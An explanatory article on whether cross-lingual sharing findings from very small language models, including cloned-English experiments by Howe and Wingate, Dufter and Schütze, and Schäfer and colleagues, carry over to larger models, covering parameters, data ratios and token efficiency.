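# Do findings from very small language models hold for larger ones? Shared cross-language representations and capacity limits

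## What small models can show and what scale may change

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most now learn from text in many languages, and it is not obvious how they handle information that appears in more than one. A model could store the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya once and use it in both English and Swahili, or it could store the fact separately for each language. Storing it twice takes more room, so sharing may affect how many languages fit in a model of a given size.

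Researchers often study both questions in models far smaller than commercial ones. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a model of about 15 million parameters on English and on a copy of English that differed only in the number assigned to each word. A model that treated the two as one language should predict text about as well as a model trained on English alone. Theirs predicted worse, even after a million training steps. Whether this tells us anything about a deployed system with 70,000 times as many parameters depends on what we expect to stay the same as a model grows, and on what kind of growth we mean.

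### The parts of a language model

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. They start at random values. During training, the program predicts each next piece of a text, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct piece more probable.

Training reduces a model's loss, which is measured in nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, averaged over all positions in the text. When trained on English alone, Howe and Wingate's 15-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.932 nats on unseen text, the same as a model that always gave the right piece a probability of about 1 in 51. When the training data also included the disguised copy, the loss was 0.154 nats higher, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 60.

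The pieces are tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts a text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Howe and Wingate's vocabulary has 16,384 entries. For a later experiment with real English and Chinese, they used the tokenizer of Qwen3, a multilingual model with a vocabulary of about 151,000 entries. The usual measure of data is D, the number of tokens in the training text.

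The model stores a list of adjustable values, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In the 15-million-parameter model, each list has 256 values and passes through eight layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. After the last layer, a second table, the same size as the table of embeddings, turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The lists of values between layers are the model's internal states, or representations.

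In a small model the two tables take up a large share of the parameters. Here they account for 8.4 million of 14.7 million, which leaves 6.3 million for the layers, where any sharing between languages after the embeddings would have to happen. In the largest model that Howe and Wingate trained, the layers have 925 million of the 984 million parameters. That model is 67 times larger in total, but its layers are about 147 times larger, so comparing total parameter counts understates how much the layers grow.

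### Sharing, transfer and the room for languages

A shared representation is an internal state or component that a model uses for the same content in more than one language. Researchers can look for one by giving the model equivalent text in two languages and comparing its internal states, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They call this similarity "alignment", which is unrelated here to making AI systems behave as people intend.

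Another way is to look at performance. Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language that comes from training on another. The curse of multilinguality works against it. Researchers first measured this curse by adding languages to a model of fixed size, and found that quality per language eventually drops. Both effects depend on how much the model shares across languages. If a model learned grammar, facts and reasoning once for all languages, adding another language would require little more than a new vocabulary. If it learns everything again for each language, the languages compete for the same parameters, and small languages also lack data. Howe and Wingate call this second outcome compartmentalization and work out its worst case. If a language supplies 5 percent of the training text, the model learns it from that 5 percent alone, so it may need up to 20 times as much text in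 total to learn the language as well as it would from text in that language only.

Features and circuits are finer units of analysis. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a word being plural. If one feature responds to both "small" in English and "petit" in French, the two languages share at least that feature. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task.

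The induction circuit is a simple example. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses it to discuss when a finding about one model applies to another. Suppose a text contains "Ms Okafor" and, some lines later, "Ms" again. The circuit needs two attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens. The first head copies the identity of the previous token into each position, so the position of "Okafor" now contains the information that "Ms" came before it. When "Ms" appears again, the second head attends to that position and raises the probability of "Okafor". In principle the circuit works just as well on French, because it only matches repeated tokens. A model can therefore use the same circuit across languages without any shared knowledge of what the words mean.

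### How to clone a language

The disguised copy of English in the opening experiment is a cloned language, made by changing only the token numbers. If the vocabulary has V = 16,384 entries and assigns the words in "dogs chase cats" the numbers below, adding V to each number produces the same sentence in the clone.

| | dogs | chase | cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English: t | 412 | 7,031 | 958 |
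| Clone: t + V | 16,796 | 23,415 | 17,342 |

Token t becomes jV + t in copy j, where the original is copy 0. In a third copy, "dogs" would become 33,180. Howe and Wingate used up to eight copies, and they note that Schäfer and colleagues used an equivalent vocabulary in 2024.

The numbers 412 and 16,796 refer to separate rows in the model's embedding table, which start from unrelated random values, but they are used in the same pattern. 412 stands in the same relation to 7,031 and 958 as 16,796 does to 23,415 and 17,342, and the same is true of every other word. A model could in theory work out the whole dictionary from these patterns. In the basic experiment, they are the only information it has for matching the words, because no stretch of text mixes the copies.

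This test is clean because a language and its clone correspond perfectly. Real languages differ in grammar, subject matter and the quality of the available text, so when a model represents English and Chinese separately, it is hard to tell whether the model missed a correspondence or there was less to find. The test is also harder than learning real languages in one respect. English and French share names, digits, punctuation and many word fragments, which could give a model a place to start, but a clone shares none of these with the original. Howe and Wingate describe the construction as a worst case, and I don't think a failure on cloned English should be read as a forecast for French.

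The clone also increases the parameter count, because a second vocabulary adds another 8.4 million parameters in the two tables. This takes the 15-million-parameter model to about 23 million. The layers stay at 6.3 million, so the model has a larger vocabulary to process with no added layer capacity.

### What small models buy, and what they cost

Small models are useful mainly because researchers can train them repeatedly. Howe and Wingate kept the English half of the training text and replaced the other half in turn with cloned English, Russian and two kinds of random noise, so any difference in the English loss had to come from the second half. Training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values, also helps researchers estimate how much the results vary by chance. Trott could compare nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters,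 because the public Pythia family of English models includes them. He examined each model at 16 points in its training, 576 snapshots in all, on a 2022 laptop.

Small models are also easier to analyze. The 15-million-parameter model has 64 attention heads, so a researcher can switch off each one, and then each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and record what stops working. The 984-million-parameter model has 1,344 heads and more than 900,000 pairs.

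The price of training follows from a standard approximation. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

Suppose that both runs use 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. A model with 15 million parameters then reads 300 million tokens, and training takes 6 × (1.5 × 10⁷) × (3 × 10⁸) = 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. A model with 8 billion parameters reads 160 billion tokens and takes about 7.7 × 10²¹. The larger model has 533 times as many parameters and costs about 284,000 times as much, because the data grows along with the model. On a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the small run takes four and a half minutes and the large one almost two and a half years. (Developers split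 large runs over many processors, which shortens the wait and leaves the bill much the same.)

Actual budgets show the same imbalance. Howe and Wingate estimate that their reported experiments took the equivalent of 2,000 to 2,500 days on one A100, a data-centre processor. About 1,800 of those days went into a single set of runs at roughly 1 billion parameters. They trained fewer models at that size, and they tried one of their remedies only on the 15-million-parameter model. Even for small models, which are easier to train repeatedly, they report single runs without confidence intervals, apart from one experiment with three seeds. They defend this on the grounds that the results move steadily in one direction as the number of copies rises, and that the main results recur at several sizes. This supports a large effect reasonably well but is rather weak evidence for a small one.

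At the other end of the scale, the French developer Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that its layers contain many alternative blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active. Mistral's documentation of November 2026 lists 52 billion active parameters, while its October preview page listed 49 billion, and neither page explains the difference. Mistral Large 4 has about 71,000 times as many parameters in total as the 15-million-parameter model, and about 3,500 times as many active ones. The developers of the leading closed models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do not disclose their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio for them.

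Small and large models differ in more than size. Howe and Wingate's cloned-language models read text in windows of 64 tokens, while Mistral Large 4 accepts a million. The larger model was trained on data covering more than 160 languages, using 3,800 processors, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, a Czech news report. Between preview and release, Mistral added three weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, whereas the small models were trained only to predict text.

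Outsiders can at least study the internals of Mistral's Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that Mistral had put the weights, the trained values of the parameters, on the public platform Hugging Face. With the weights, researchers can compare internal states across languages or switch components off. But the weights don't let them repeat the training with Swahili left out, which is often the experiment they would want for questions about cause.

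### Direction, size and mechanism

Suppose someone repeats the cloned-English experiment with a model a thousand times larger. The direction of the finding carries over if the second copy again raises the loss at all. The size carries over if the loss rises by a similar amount, but the answer can depend on the unit of measurement. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a gap of 0.154 nats can take far more training to close late in training than early on. A penalty that stays constant in nats may therefore grow when measured in training steps.

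Larger models can show symptoms similar to those of small models without sharing their cause, which here is that the model has learned the same structure twice. Howe and Wingate cite two studies of larger models. Ifergan and colleagues (2024) found that models of 7 billion parameters know more than three times as many facts when a correct answer in any language counts as they know in the average language. Goldman and colleagues (2025) found that leading models, when they answer without a reasoning stage, consistently fail to recall facts in one language that Wikipedia has only in another. Both results would occur if models stored facts separately for each language, but they might also occur if models stored a fact once and could retrieve it only from some prompts. Calderon and colleagues (2026), whom Howe and Wingate also cite, found such retrieval failures within a single language, where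 models completed a fact in a Wikipedia-like passage but missed it when asked a question. Howe and Wingate accept that the evidence from large models is too narrow to confirm their explanation.

The opposite case, where the mechanism carries over to a larger model but its effect on the loss disappears, is easier to overlook. A large model with spare capacity could keep two complete copies of English with almost no increase in loss. Someone who measured only the loss would then wrongly conclude that the model had merged the languages.

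For mechanisms there is the further problem of what counts as the same one. Two models of different sizes have different numbers of layers and heads, and even in two models of identical design nothing ties a given job to a given head. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

- functional: components in both models do the same job;
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training;
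- positional: they sit at a similar depth;
- relational: they connect to other components in the same way;
- configurational: they occupy a similar region in the space of possible parameter values.

A mechanism must at least perform the same function in small and large models to count as the same mechanism. Other properties can change separately. In the Pythia models, the heads that attend to the preceding token matched better in when they emerged during training than in their position in the network. For claims about representations shared across languages, a component's function and connections matter most. Whether a component used for both English and Chinese is in layer 4 or layer 40 matters little.

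In theory, greater scale could either increase or reduce sharing between languages. A small model has more to gain from sharing, since every duplicate representation displaces something else, while a large one has room for duplicates. Yet the 15-million-parameter model kept its duplicates despite the capacity they used, so limited capacity was not enough to make it share. A larger model might also be better at finding the correspondence between languages. Trott mentions a hypothesis from Huh and colleagues (2024) that suggests this, in which larger models with more data come to represent the world more alike. However, it concerns similarity between models, not between two languages inside one model. Howe and Wingate themselves allow that compartmentalization may disappear with scale.

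### Parameters, data and the ratio between them

"Scale" can mean more parameters, more training data, or more tokens per parameter. Since the third is the second divided by the first, no experiment can change one of them and hold the other two still. Starting from the small run in the cost example, there are three simple ways to grow:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
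| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 15 million | 300 million | 20 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Ten times the parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 2 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten times the data | 15 million | 3 billion | 200 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ten times both | 150 million | 3 billion | 20 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The figure of 20 comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla. For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and the lowest loss comes at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The rule accounts only for the computation used in training. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

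Howe and Wingate trained all their main models on about 131 billion tokens, which they describe as 6 to 5,000 times the Chinchilla amount. Their 15-million-parameter model read roughly 8,900 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 71 trillion tokens to match that ratio.

The ratio matters because learning each copy separately hurts a model in two ways. Early in training, it slows learning, since each copy benefits only from its own share of the text. More training can make up for that. Late in training, the model runs out of capacity, its loss levels off at a higher value, and more text no longer helps. A model trained on 8,900 tokens per parameter is well into the second stage. A model trained on 20 may still be in the first, and a penalty measured in one stage is a poor estimate of the penalty in the other.

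With the data held fixed, the ratio of tokens to parameters also falls as models get bigger. In Howe and Wingate's models, it drops from about 109,000 tokens per parameter in the smallest to 133 in the largest. In the Pythia models that Trott examined, which were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, it drops from about 21,000 to 730. If an effect shrinks along such a series, the extra parameters may be responsible, or the larger models may be further from their capacity limits. To separate the two explanations, a study has to vary parameters and data independently, which means training the large models several times.

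In their experiments with real languages, Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on 767 million tokens each of English and Chinese Wikipedia. One pass over that text gives the smallest model about 18 tokens per parameter and the largest about 2.5. Because the larger models were increasingly undertrained, Howe and Wingate make no claim about how larger models handle the two languages.

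## Cloned languages in small BERT and GPT-2 models

If a small model shares structure between languages because it has no room for duplicates, a larger model should share less. Two studies before Howe and Wingate's tested this on cloned English, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a model with 88 million parameters matched words between English and its clone less well than a model with 1 million. In the other, the largest of three models benefited most from a rare clone's connection to a common one. The two studies measured different things, and their models were trained on very different amounts of text relative to their size.

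### The first clone

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to explain a puzzle about BERT, a Google language model trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. The multilingual version learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, with no dictionary or translated text. Yet after further training on a task in English, it could often do the same task in other languages. One explanation was that languages share word fragments, which lead the model to represent the rest of their vocabularies in similar ways.

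To remove the shared fragments, K and colleagues added a large constant to the code of every character in English text and called the result Fake-English. They trained a BERT on English and Fake-English, then taught it XNLI using only Fake-English examples. In XNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The trained model got 78.0 percent right in Fake-English and 77.5 percent in English. When Fake-English replaced English as the partner of Spanish, Hindi or Russian, accuracy in those languages fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, so shared fragments were not what made transfer work.

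### Scarce parameters as a reason to share

Dufter and Schütze (2020) proposed in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* that BERT links languages because it has too few parameters to treat them separately. Training rewards the model only for predicting hidden tokens, not for linking words that mean the same thing. A model with enough parameters can make these predictions in each language independently, but a smaller one has to use its parameters efficiently, and one way is to store what the languages have in common only once.

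To test this, Dufter and Schütze used a reduced BERT with 12 layers, lists of 64 values and about 1 million parameters. The standard BERT also has 12 layers, but its lists hold 768 values, and with their small vocabulary it has 88 million parameters. They trained both models on a simplified English New Testament of 17,000 sentences and 228,000 words, together with a clone of it made by shifting the token numbers, so every sentence appeared in both languages. They trained each version with five random seeds, for 100 passes through the text each time. One training run of the small model took under 40 minutes on one graphics card.

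To measure sharing, they used two matching tests. In sentence retrieval, they averaged a model's internal states over an English sentence and looked for the most similar average among all the cloned sentences. The result, ρ, is the proportion of cases in which the nearest one was the right one, averaged over both directions. Word translation, τ, is the same test with single words. They ran both tests on the embeddings (layer 0) and on the states at layer 8, and took the mean:

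μ = ¼ (τ₀ + τ₈ + ρ₀ + ρ₈)

A model that finds every match scores 1, and an untrained model scored 0.

| | 1 million parameters | 88 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word translation, layer 0 | .88 | .63 |
| Word translation, layer 8 | .79 | .47 |
| Sentence retrieval, layer 0 | .16 | .27 |
| Sentence retrieval, layer 8 | .97 | .97 |
| Multilinguality score μ | .70 | .58 |

The larger model scored lower, as the hypothesis predicts, but the whole drop came from single words. On sentences, it did as well as the small model at layer 8 and better at layer 0. It found the right sentence 97 percent of the time, so it had not separated the two languages.

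The gap became much wider when Dufter and Schütze removed three remaining links between the languages. BERT has an embedding for each position in a sentence, and English and its clone normally share these embeddings, along with special tokens such as the one that marks a blank. Also, in a tenth of the cases where BERT has to predict a token, training replaces that token with a random one, which can come from the other language. When only the position embeddings were separated, the small model scored .30 and the large one .01. With all three links removed, the small model scored .12 and the large one .00, although the large model fitted its training text very closely.

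Dufter and Schütze conclude that multilinguality requires a limited number of parameters. Their results support a weaker claim, since the large model still scored .58 with the links between the languages intact. Spare capacity allowed the model to separate the languages, but it did so fully only when there was also little to connect them.

### Whether the larger model had enough training

A lower score could also mean that the larger model needed longer to find the correspondence. In one sense it had plenty of training, since its perplexity on the training text was 2, against 9 for the small model. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 9 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 1 in 9.) On unseen text its perplexity was 261, worse than the small model's 217, which is a sign that it had memorized rather than generalized.

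But the multilinguality score rose late in both models, and in the large one it rose mostly after perplexity on unseen text had started to get worse. Dufter and Schütze observe that models become more multilingual the longer they train. They stopped both models after 100 passes, so the large one's score may still have been rising. They also chose the small model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, by trying six values. For the large model they used the original BERT's value, which was 20 times lower. The difference between .70 and .58 is therefore weak evidence about capacity.

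The score of .00 is better supported. To address the objection, Dufter and Schütze trained the large model with the three cut links for 250 passes. Its score stayed at .00, while its perplexity on unseen text rose from 270 to 1,111, so more training of the same kind would hardly have helped. A different learning rate might have, but the model does seem to hold two languages with no detectable connection between them.

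It is unclear how far that case generalizes. The text and its clone together contain about 456,000 words, so the large model had about 190 parameters for every word of training text. No one trains a practical language model with so many parameters per word. Dufter and Schütze concede that a model with too many parameters for 104 Wikipedias would be hard to build, and they suspect that multilingual BERT has too few.

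They also tested real languages, using up to a gigabyte of Wikipedia text each in English, German and Hindi. Cutting the three links again lowered the accuracy of models trained on the XNLI task in English, from 57 to 37 percent in German and from 45 to 38 percent in Hindi. Always giving the most common answer would score 33 percent. They present this as confirmation that their findings transfer to a larger setting. It does confirm the finding about the links, but they ran these experiments only on the large architecture, because the 1-million-parameter model performed poorly on that much text. The comparison between small and large models, which concerns capacity, is therefore based only on the New Testament.

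### Other evidence on capacity

K and colleagues had already varied the number of parameters, using far more text, in the experiments that introduced Fake-English. They trained 12-layer models on Fake-English and Russian, then trained them on XNLI in Fake-English and measured how much lower the models scored in Russian.

| Parameters | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 million | 65.5 | 46.6 | 18.9 |
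| 11.8 million | 71.3 | 56.3 | 15.0 |
| 29.7 million | 76.6 | 61.4 | 15.2 |
| 132.8 million | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 283.1 million | 79.6 | 65.4 | 14.2 |

The gap in the table narrows at first as models get larger, then stays about the same. If limited capacity were the main reason models share representations across languages, the gap should widen. The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. Among models with roughly 136 million parameters, the gap was 21.6 points with one layer and 11.3 with 24. These gaps are an indirect measure of sharing, because a weak model may do badly in Russian just because it is weak. Still, larger models transferred no worse than small ones over a 67-fold range of sizes.

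The amount of text probably accounts for much of the conflict. K and colleagues used a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. Dufter and Schütze's real-language experiment used a sample of that size, which contained 8.5 million sentences, about 500 times as many as the simplified New Testament, so even 283 million parameters were far less plentiful relative to the text. *What makes multilingual BERT multilingual?* (2020) supports this explanation. When BERT had only 200,000 sentences per language, it aligned words across languages less well than Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler methods that give each word one fixed list of values. The paper suggests that more capacity may not consistently help or hurt cross-lingual ability, and that the effect depends on the amount of data.

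Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) start from the capacity hypothesis in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They follow three multilingual models through training: two public BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and their own model, with about 257 million. After 1,000 training steps, a simple classifier could identify the input language from the 560-million-parameter model's internal states at any layer. After 400,000 steps, the classifier's accuracy had dropped to 57 percent at the first layer and had also fallen in the middle layers. Over the same period, the neurons that responded to a concept such as "house" became more similar across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank interpret this as compression, in which a model first memorizes each language and then merges them to save space.

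The hypothesis predicts that sequence, which resembles the late rise in Dufter and Schütze's small model. But the sequence would look much the same if correspondences between languages just take a long time to find. Watching one model train cannot separate the two explanations, because that requires changing the model's capacity while keeping its training text the same. Riemenschneider and Frank confirm their main findings in the 7.1-billion-parameter model, so whatever drives the merging still operates at that size.

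Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* by changing the data while keeping capacity fixed. They trained models of about 2 million parameters on invented facts about people's births and deaths, written in two artificial languages. The models recalled more than 99 percent of the facts in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Scarce capacity can't explain that range, since the models were of similar size.

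Blum and colleagues attribute it to two properties of the text. A language is informative if knowing which language a text is in helps to predict its content, as when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. It is extractable if it is easy to recognize. When both hold, a model learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts, and then stores the facts separately for each language. To test this, they added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages. Cross-language accuracy improved, although they had not increased the number of facts that appeared in both.

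By this account, clones should be rather hard to merge, because every token identifies the language, and knowing the language rules out half the vocabulary for the next token. This may partly explain why the small models in the opening experiment kept their duplicates, though Blum and colleagues did not test full clones of natural text.

### How much a token is worth

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, ran the clone experiment on GPT-2-style models instead of BERT. These models predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They had 11, 85 or 303 million parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Most of the results come from the 85-million-parameter model, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books.

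Their data also made the task harder than Dufter and Schütze's did. Each passage went to one of the clones at random, so no sentence appeared in both. When Dufter and Schütze gave their small model one half of the New Testament in English and the other half in the clone, the model's score fell from .70 to .25, even with twice as many passes through the text.

Schäfer and colleagues express their results as token efficiency. They first trained models on English alone with different amounts of text, and fitted a curve that relates the number of tokens to perplexity. For any clone in a mixed model, the curve then shows how many tokens an English-only model would need to reach the same perplexity. Token efficiency is that number divided by the number of tokens the mixed model actually saw in that clone:

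token efficiency = (tokens an English-only model would need) / (tokens seen in the clone)

A model that reads 90 percent of its text in one clone and 10 percent in the other sees 120 million tokens of the rare clone and reaches a perplexity of 32.8 on it. An English-only model trained on 120 million tokens reaches only 48.4. According to the curve, it would need about 250 million tokens to reach 32.8. That is 2.08 times as many, so each token of the rare clone was as useful as about two tokens in English-only training. The extra benefit must come from text in the other clone.

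A value below 1 means the second language hurt performance. With a 50/50 split, both clones scored 0.89. The model saw 600 million tokens of each and did about as well as an English-only model would on 534 million. Two separate models, each trained on half the text, would have had lower perplexity, although together they would have had twice as many layers.

Token efficiencies from different mixes are not directly comparable, because the maximum possible value depends on the clone's share of the text. A model that treated all clones as one language would learn each from the full 1.2 billion tokens, so the token efficiency would be 2 for a clone with half the text and 10 for a clone with a tenth of it. The last column below gives this maximum, ignoring any loss from the larger vocabulary.

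| Mix | Clone | Tokens seen | Perplexity | Token efficiency | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | either | 600 million | 26.1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 90/10 | common | 1.08 billion | 22.5 | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| 90/10 | rare | 120 million | 32.8 | 2.08 | 10 |
| Ten equal clones | any | 120 million | about 35.6 | about 1.7 | 10 |
| One at 50%, nine at 5.6% | common | 600 million | 24.6 | 1.15 | 2 |
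| One at 50%, nine at 5.6% | rare | 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 | 18 |

The model was far from merging the clones in every mix, except for the common clone in the 90/10 mix, which had little to gain from merging. Uneven mixes still clearly helped. In the last row, the model predicted a rare clone with only 67 million tokens better than it predicted any of ten equal clones with 120 million each.

Schäfer and colleagues, citing Dufter and Schütze, suggest that ten equal clones did better than two because a model with limited capacity had to share representations across so many languages. That is possible, but going from two clones to ten also cut the text per clone from 600 million tokens to 120 million. A model with so little text in one language has much more to gain from what it learns in the others. Two clones with 120 million tokens each would be a useful control.

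### Signs of sharing inside the model

Better prediction of the rare clone could in principle come about without matching its words to those of the common one, so Schäfer and colleagues also looked at the model's internals. In the 50/50 model, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, hardly more than random pairs. With an uneven mix it rose to 0.28, and it was higher for frequent tokens. (The paper's main text gives 0.28 for a 90/10 split and its appendix gives the same number for 95/5.)

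The gradients changed even more. A gradient is the set of parameter adjustments computed from a piece of text during training. For the same passage in both clones, the gradients had an average similarity of 0.07 in the 50/50 model, so training on one clone did almost nothing for the other. The average was 0.53 in the 90/10 model, where a good part of each adjustment served both clones. This is the study's best evidence that the 90/10 model used some of the same machinery for both.

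The internal states are harder to interpret. At layer 4, the similarity between corresponding tokens was 0.96 in the 90/10 model, but it was still 0.88 in the 50/50 model, whose token efficiency showed no sign of sharing. Internal states of language models often point in broadly similar directions whatever the text is about, so high similarity between two languages is little evidence of sharing without a comparison to unrelated text. Schäfer and colleagues provide that comparison for the embeddings but not for these states.

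### More text and larger models

Schäfer and colleagues then varied the amount of text and the model size separately. Doubling the text for the 50/50 mix lowered token efficiency from 0.89 to 0.73, and tripling it lowered efficiency to 0.64. Perplexity kept improving, from 26.1 to 23.3 and then 22.2, but more slowly than it would have in a single-language model. This is consistent with the model starting to lose capacity to its duplicates.

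By contrast, the token efficiency of the rare clone in the 90/10 mix rose from 2.08 to more than 3 when the amount of text doubled. At 4.8 billion tokens, four times the original amount, the 90/10 model predicted both clones better than the 50/50 model did, even though it had seen only 480 million tokens of the rare clone and the 50/50 model had seen 2.4 billion. Increasing model size had the same effect, with the 90/10 mix again giving better results on both clones than an even split at 303 million parameters.

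Larger models seem to share more here, the opposite of what Dufter and Schütze found. But the three sizes do not form a simple trend, because the 11-million-parameter model also benefited more from the uneven mix than the 85-million-parameter one did. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the smallest model may share because it lacks capacity, and the largest because larger models generalize better. Both explanations may be true, but one model at each end is too few to confirm either. The result does rule out a simple rule that more parameters mean less sharing, at least when the training text is not tiny. The 303-million-parameter model was trained on about 4 tokens for each parameter outside its embedding tables, with little or no repeated text. Dufter and Schütze's large model had 190 parameters for each word and was trained on each word 100 times. Howe and Wingate later trained models of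 up to about 1 billion parameters on even mixes of cloned languages, and other experiments have used clones at 7 billion.

Because uneven mixes helped, Schäfer and colleagues also tried them when training on equal total amounts of two languages. The first clone made up 90 percent of the text in the first half of training and 10 percent in the second, so both clones had the same total but one was dominant at every point. With three times the standard amount of text, perplexity was 21.5 and 19.3 on the two clones, compared with 22.2 on each under an even mix. When the model was trained on only one clone in each half, it forgot the first almost completely.

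### From clones to English and French

For French, Schäfer and colleagues used public-domain books and a separate tokenizer. They ran the experiments once with entirely separate vocabularies, as for the clones, and once with a merged vocabulary in which identical word fragments shared a token number.

| | Even split | Rarer language in a 90/10 split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two English clones | 0.89 | 2.08 |
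| English and French, separate vocabularies | 0.85 and 0.82 | 1.10 (English), 1.05 (French) |
| English and French, merged vocabulary | 0.91 and 0.88 | 1.33 (English), 1.27 (French) |

In the even mix, the real languages behaved much like clones. In the uneven mix, the rarer language again gained, but much less than the rare clone did, and the internal evidence for sharing disappeared. With separate vocabularies, the gradient similarity between English and French was 0.04 in the even mix and 0.05 in the uneven mix. With the merged vocabulary, it was slightly higher in the even mix, at 0.17 against 0.14. Schäfer and colleagues call the role of imbalance in real languages inconclusive.

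Training on more text also had the opposite effect with English and French. It had raised token efficiency for the rare clone from 2 to more than 3, but it lowered token efficiency for the rarer of the two real languages to below 1, even with the merged vocabulary. The effect of model size did carry over from clones to real languages. Larger models had higher token efficiency in both the even and the uneven mix, and it nearly doubled for the rarer language.

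The training schedule that had helped both cloned languages did worse than an even mix on English and French, especially English. With three times the standard text and a merged vocabulary, the even mix gave perplexities of 21.8 for English and 16.0 for French, while the schedule gave 25.1 and 16.2. Schäfer and colleagues also tried more complicated schedules, but none beat the even mix on both languages.

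Testing clones in ever larger models therefore does not show whether a result also holds for real languages. Howe and Wingate call clones a worst case, while Schäfer and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what real languages without shared tokens could gain. Both descriptions can be right, because a failure on clones may come from the lack of shared tokens and a success from the perfect match between the languages. Neither result has to recur with a real language such as French.

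The two steps may not be fully independent. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that models of the size they trained rely mostly on surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow each other. Clones share these patterns, while English and French largely do not. If larger models rely more on meaning, which translates well, real languages could behave more like clones as models grow. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that large-scale training on uneven mixes of real languages produces grammatical concepts that generalize across languages as well as those from balanced mixes. Larger models evidently do share representations between real languages, but a dominant language does not seem to cause this sharing, at least for grammar.

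## Up to eight copies of English in models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters

Schäfer and colleagues trained most of their cloned-language models on 1.2 billion tokens, too few to see what happens once a model has learned nearly all it can. Howe and Wingate trained each of theirs on about 131 billion tokens. They used up to eight copies of English, always in equal shares, and six model sizes, the largest with almost a billion parameters. The loss went up as they added copies. They devote much of their work to trying to explain why the models did not merge the copies when merging would have helped.

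### Six sizes and a fixed amount of text

Each training step used 2,048 windows of 64 tokens, and a run lasted about a million steps. Every model therefore trained on the same total number of tokens, divided among its copies of English. With eight copies (c = 8 in Howe and Wingate's notation), each copy got about 16 billion tokens.

| Parameters in the layers | Total, one copy | Total, eight copies | Tokens per parameter, one copy | Tokens per parameter, eight copies |
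| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 million | 1.2 million | 8.5 million | 109,000 | 15,400 |
| 0.4 million | 2.5 million | 17.2 million | 52,400 | 7,600 |
| 1.6 million | 5.8 million | 35.1 million | 22,600 | 3,700 |
| 6.3 million | 14.7 million | 73.4 million | 8,900 | 1,800 |
| 25.2 million | 41.9 million | 159 million | 3,100 | 820 |
| 925 million | 984 million | 1.39 billion | 133 | 94 |

The extra vocabularies make the smallest model seven times as large and the largest model 41 percent larger. The smallest model's layers still have only 100,000 parameters.

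Every ratio in the table is well above the usual 20 tokens per parameter. But if the largest model learned each copy separately, it would have trained on only about 17 tokens per copy for each of its original 984 million parameters, compared with about 1,100 for the 14.7-million-parameter model. A penalty in the largest model may therefore come partly from too little training text, which longer training could fix.

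Two other choices affect how far the results generalize. Howe and Wingate added a learned signal to each token to mark which copy it belongs to, so that the models would not use capacity to work this out. If Blum and colleagues are right, this could make the copies even harder to merge. Howe and Wingate also used a constant learning rate of 0.00002 at every model size, which is low for small models.

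### Measuring the delay

To measure how much the extra copies delay learning, Howe and Wingate compare the training steps that two models of the same design need to reach the same loss:

slowdown at loss L = (steps needed with c copies) / (steps needed with English alone)

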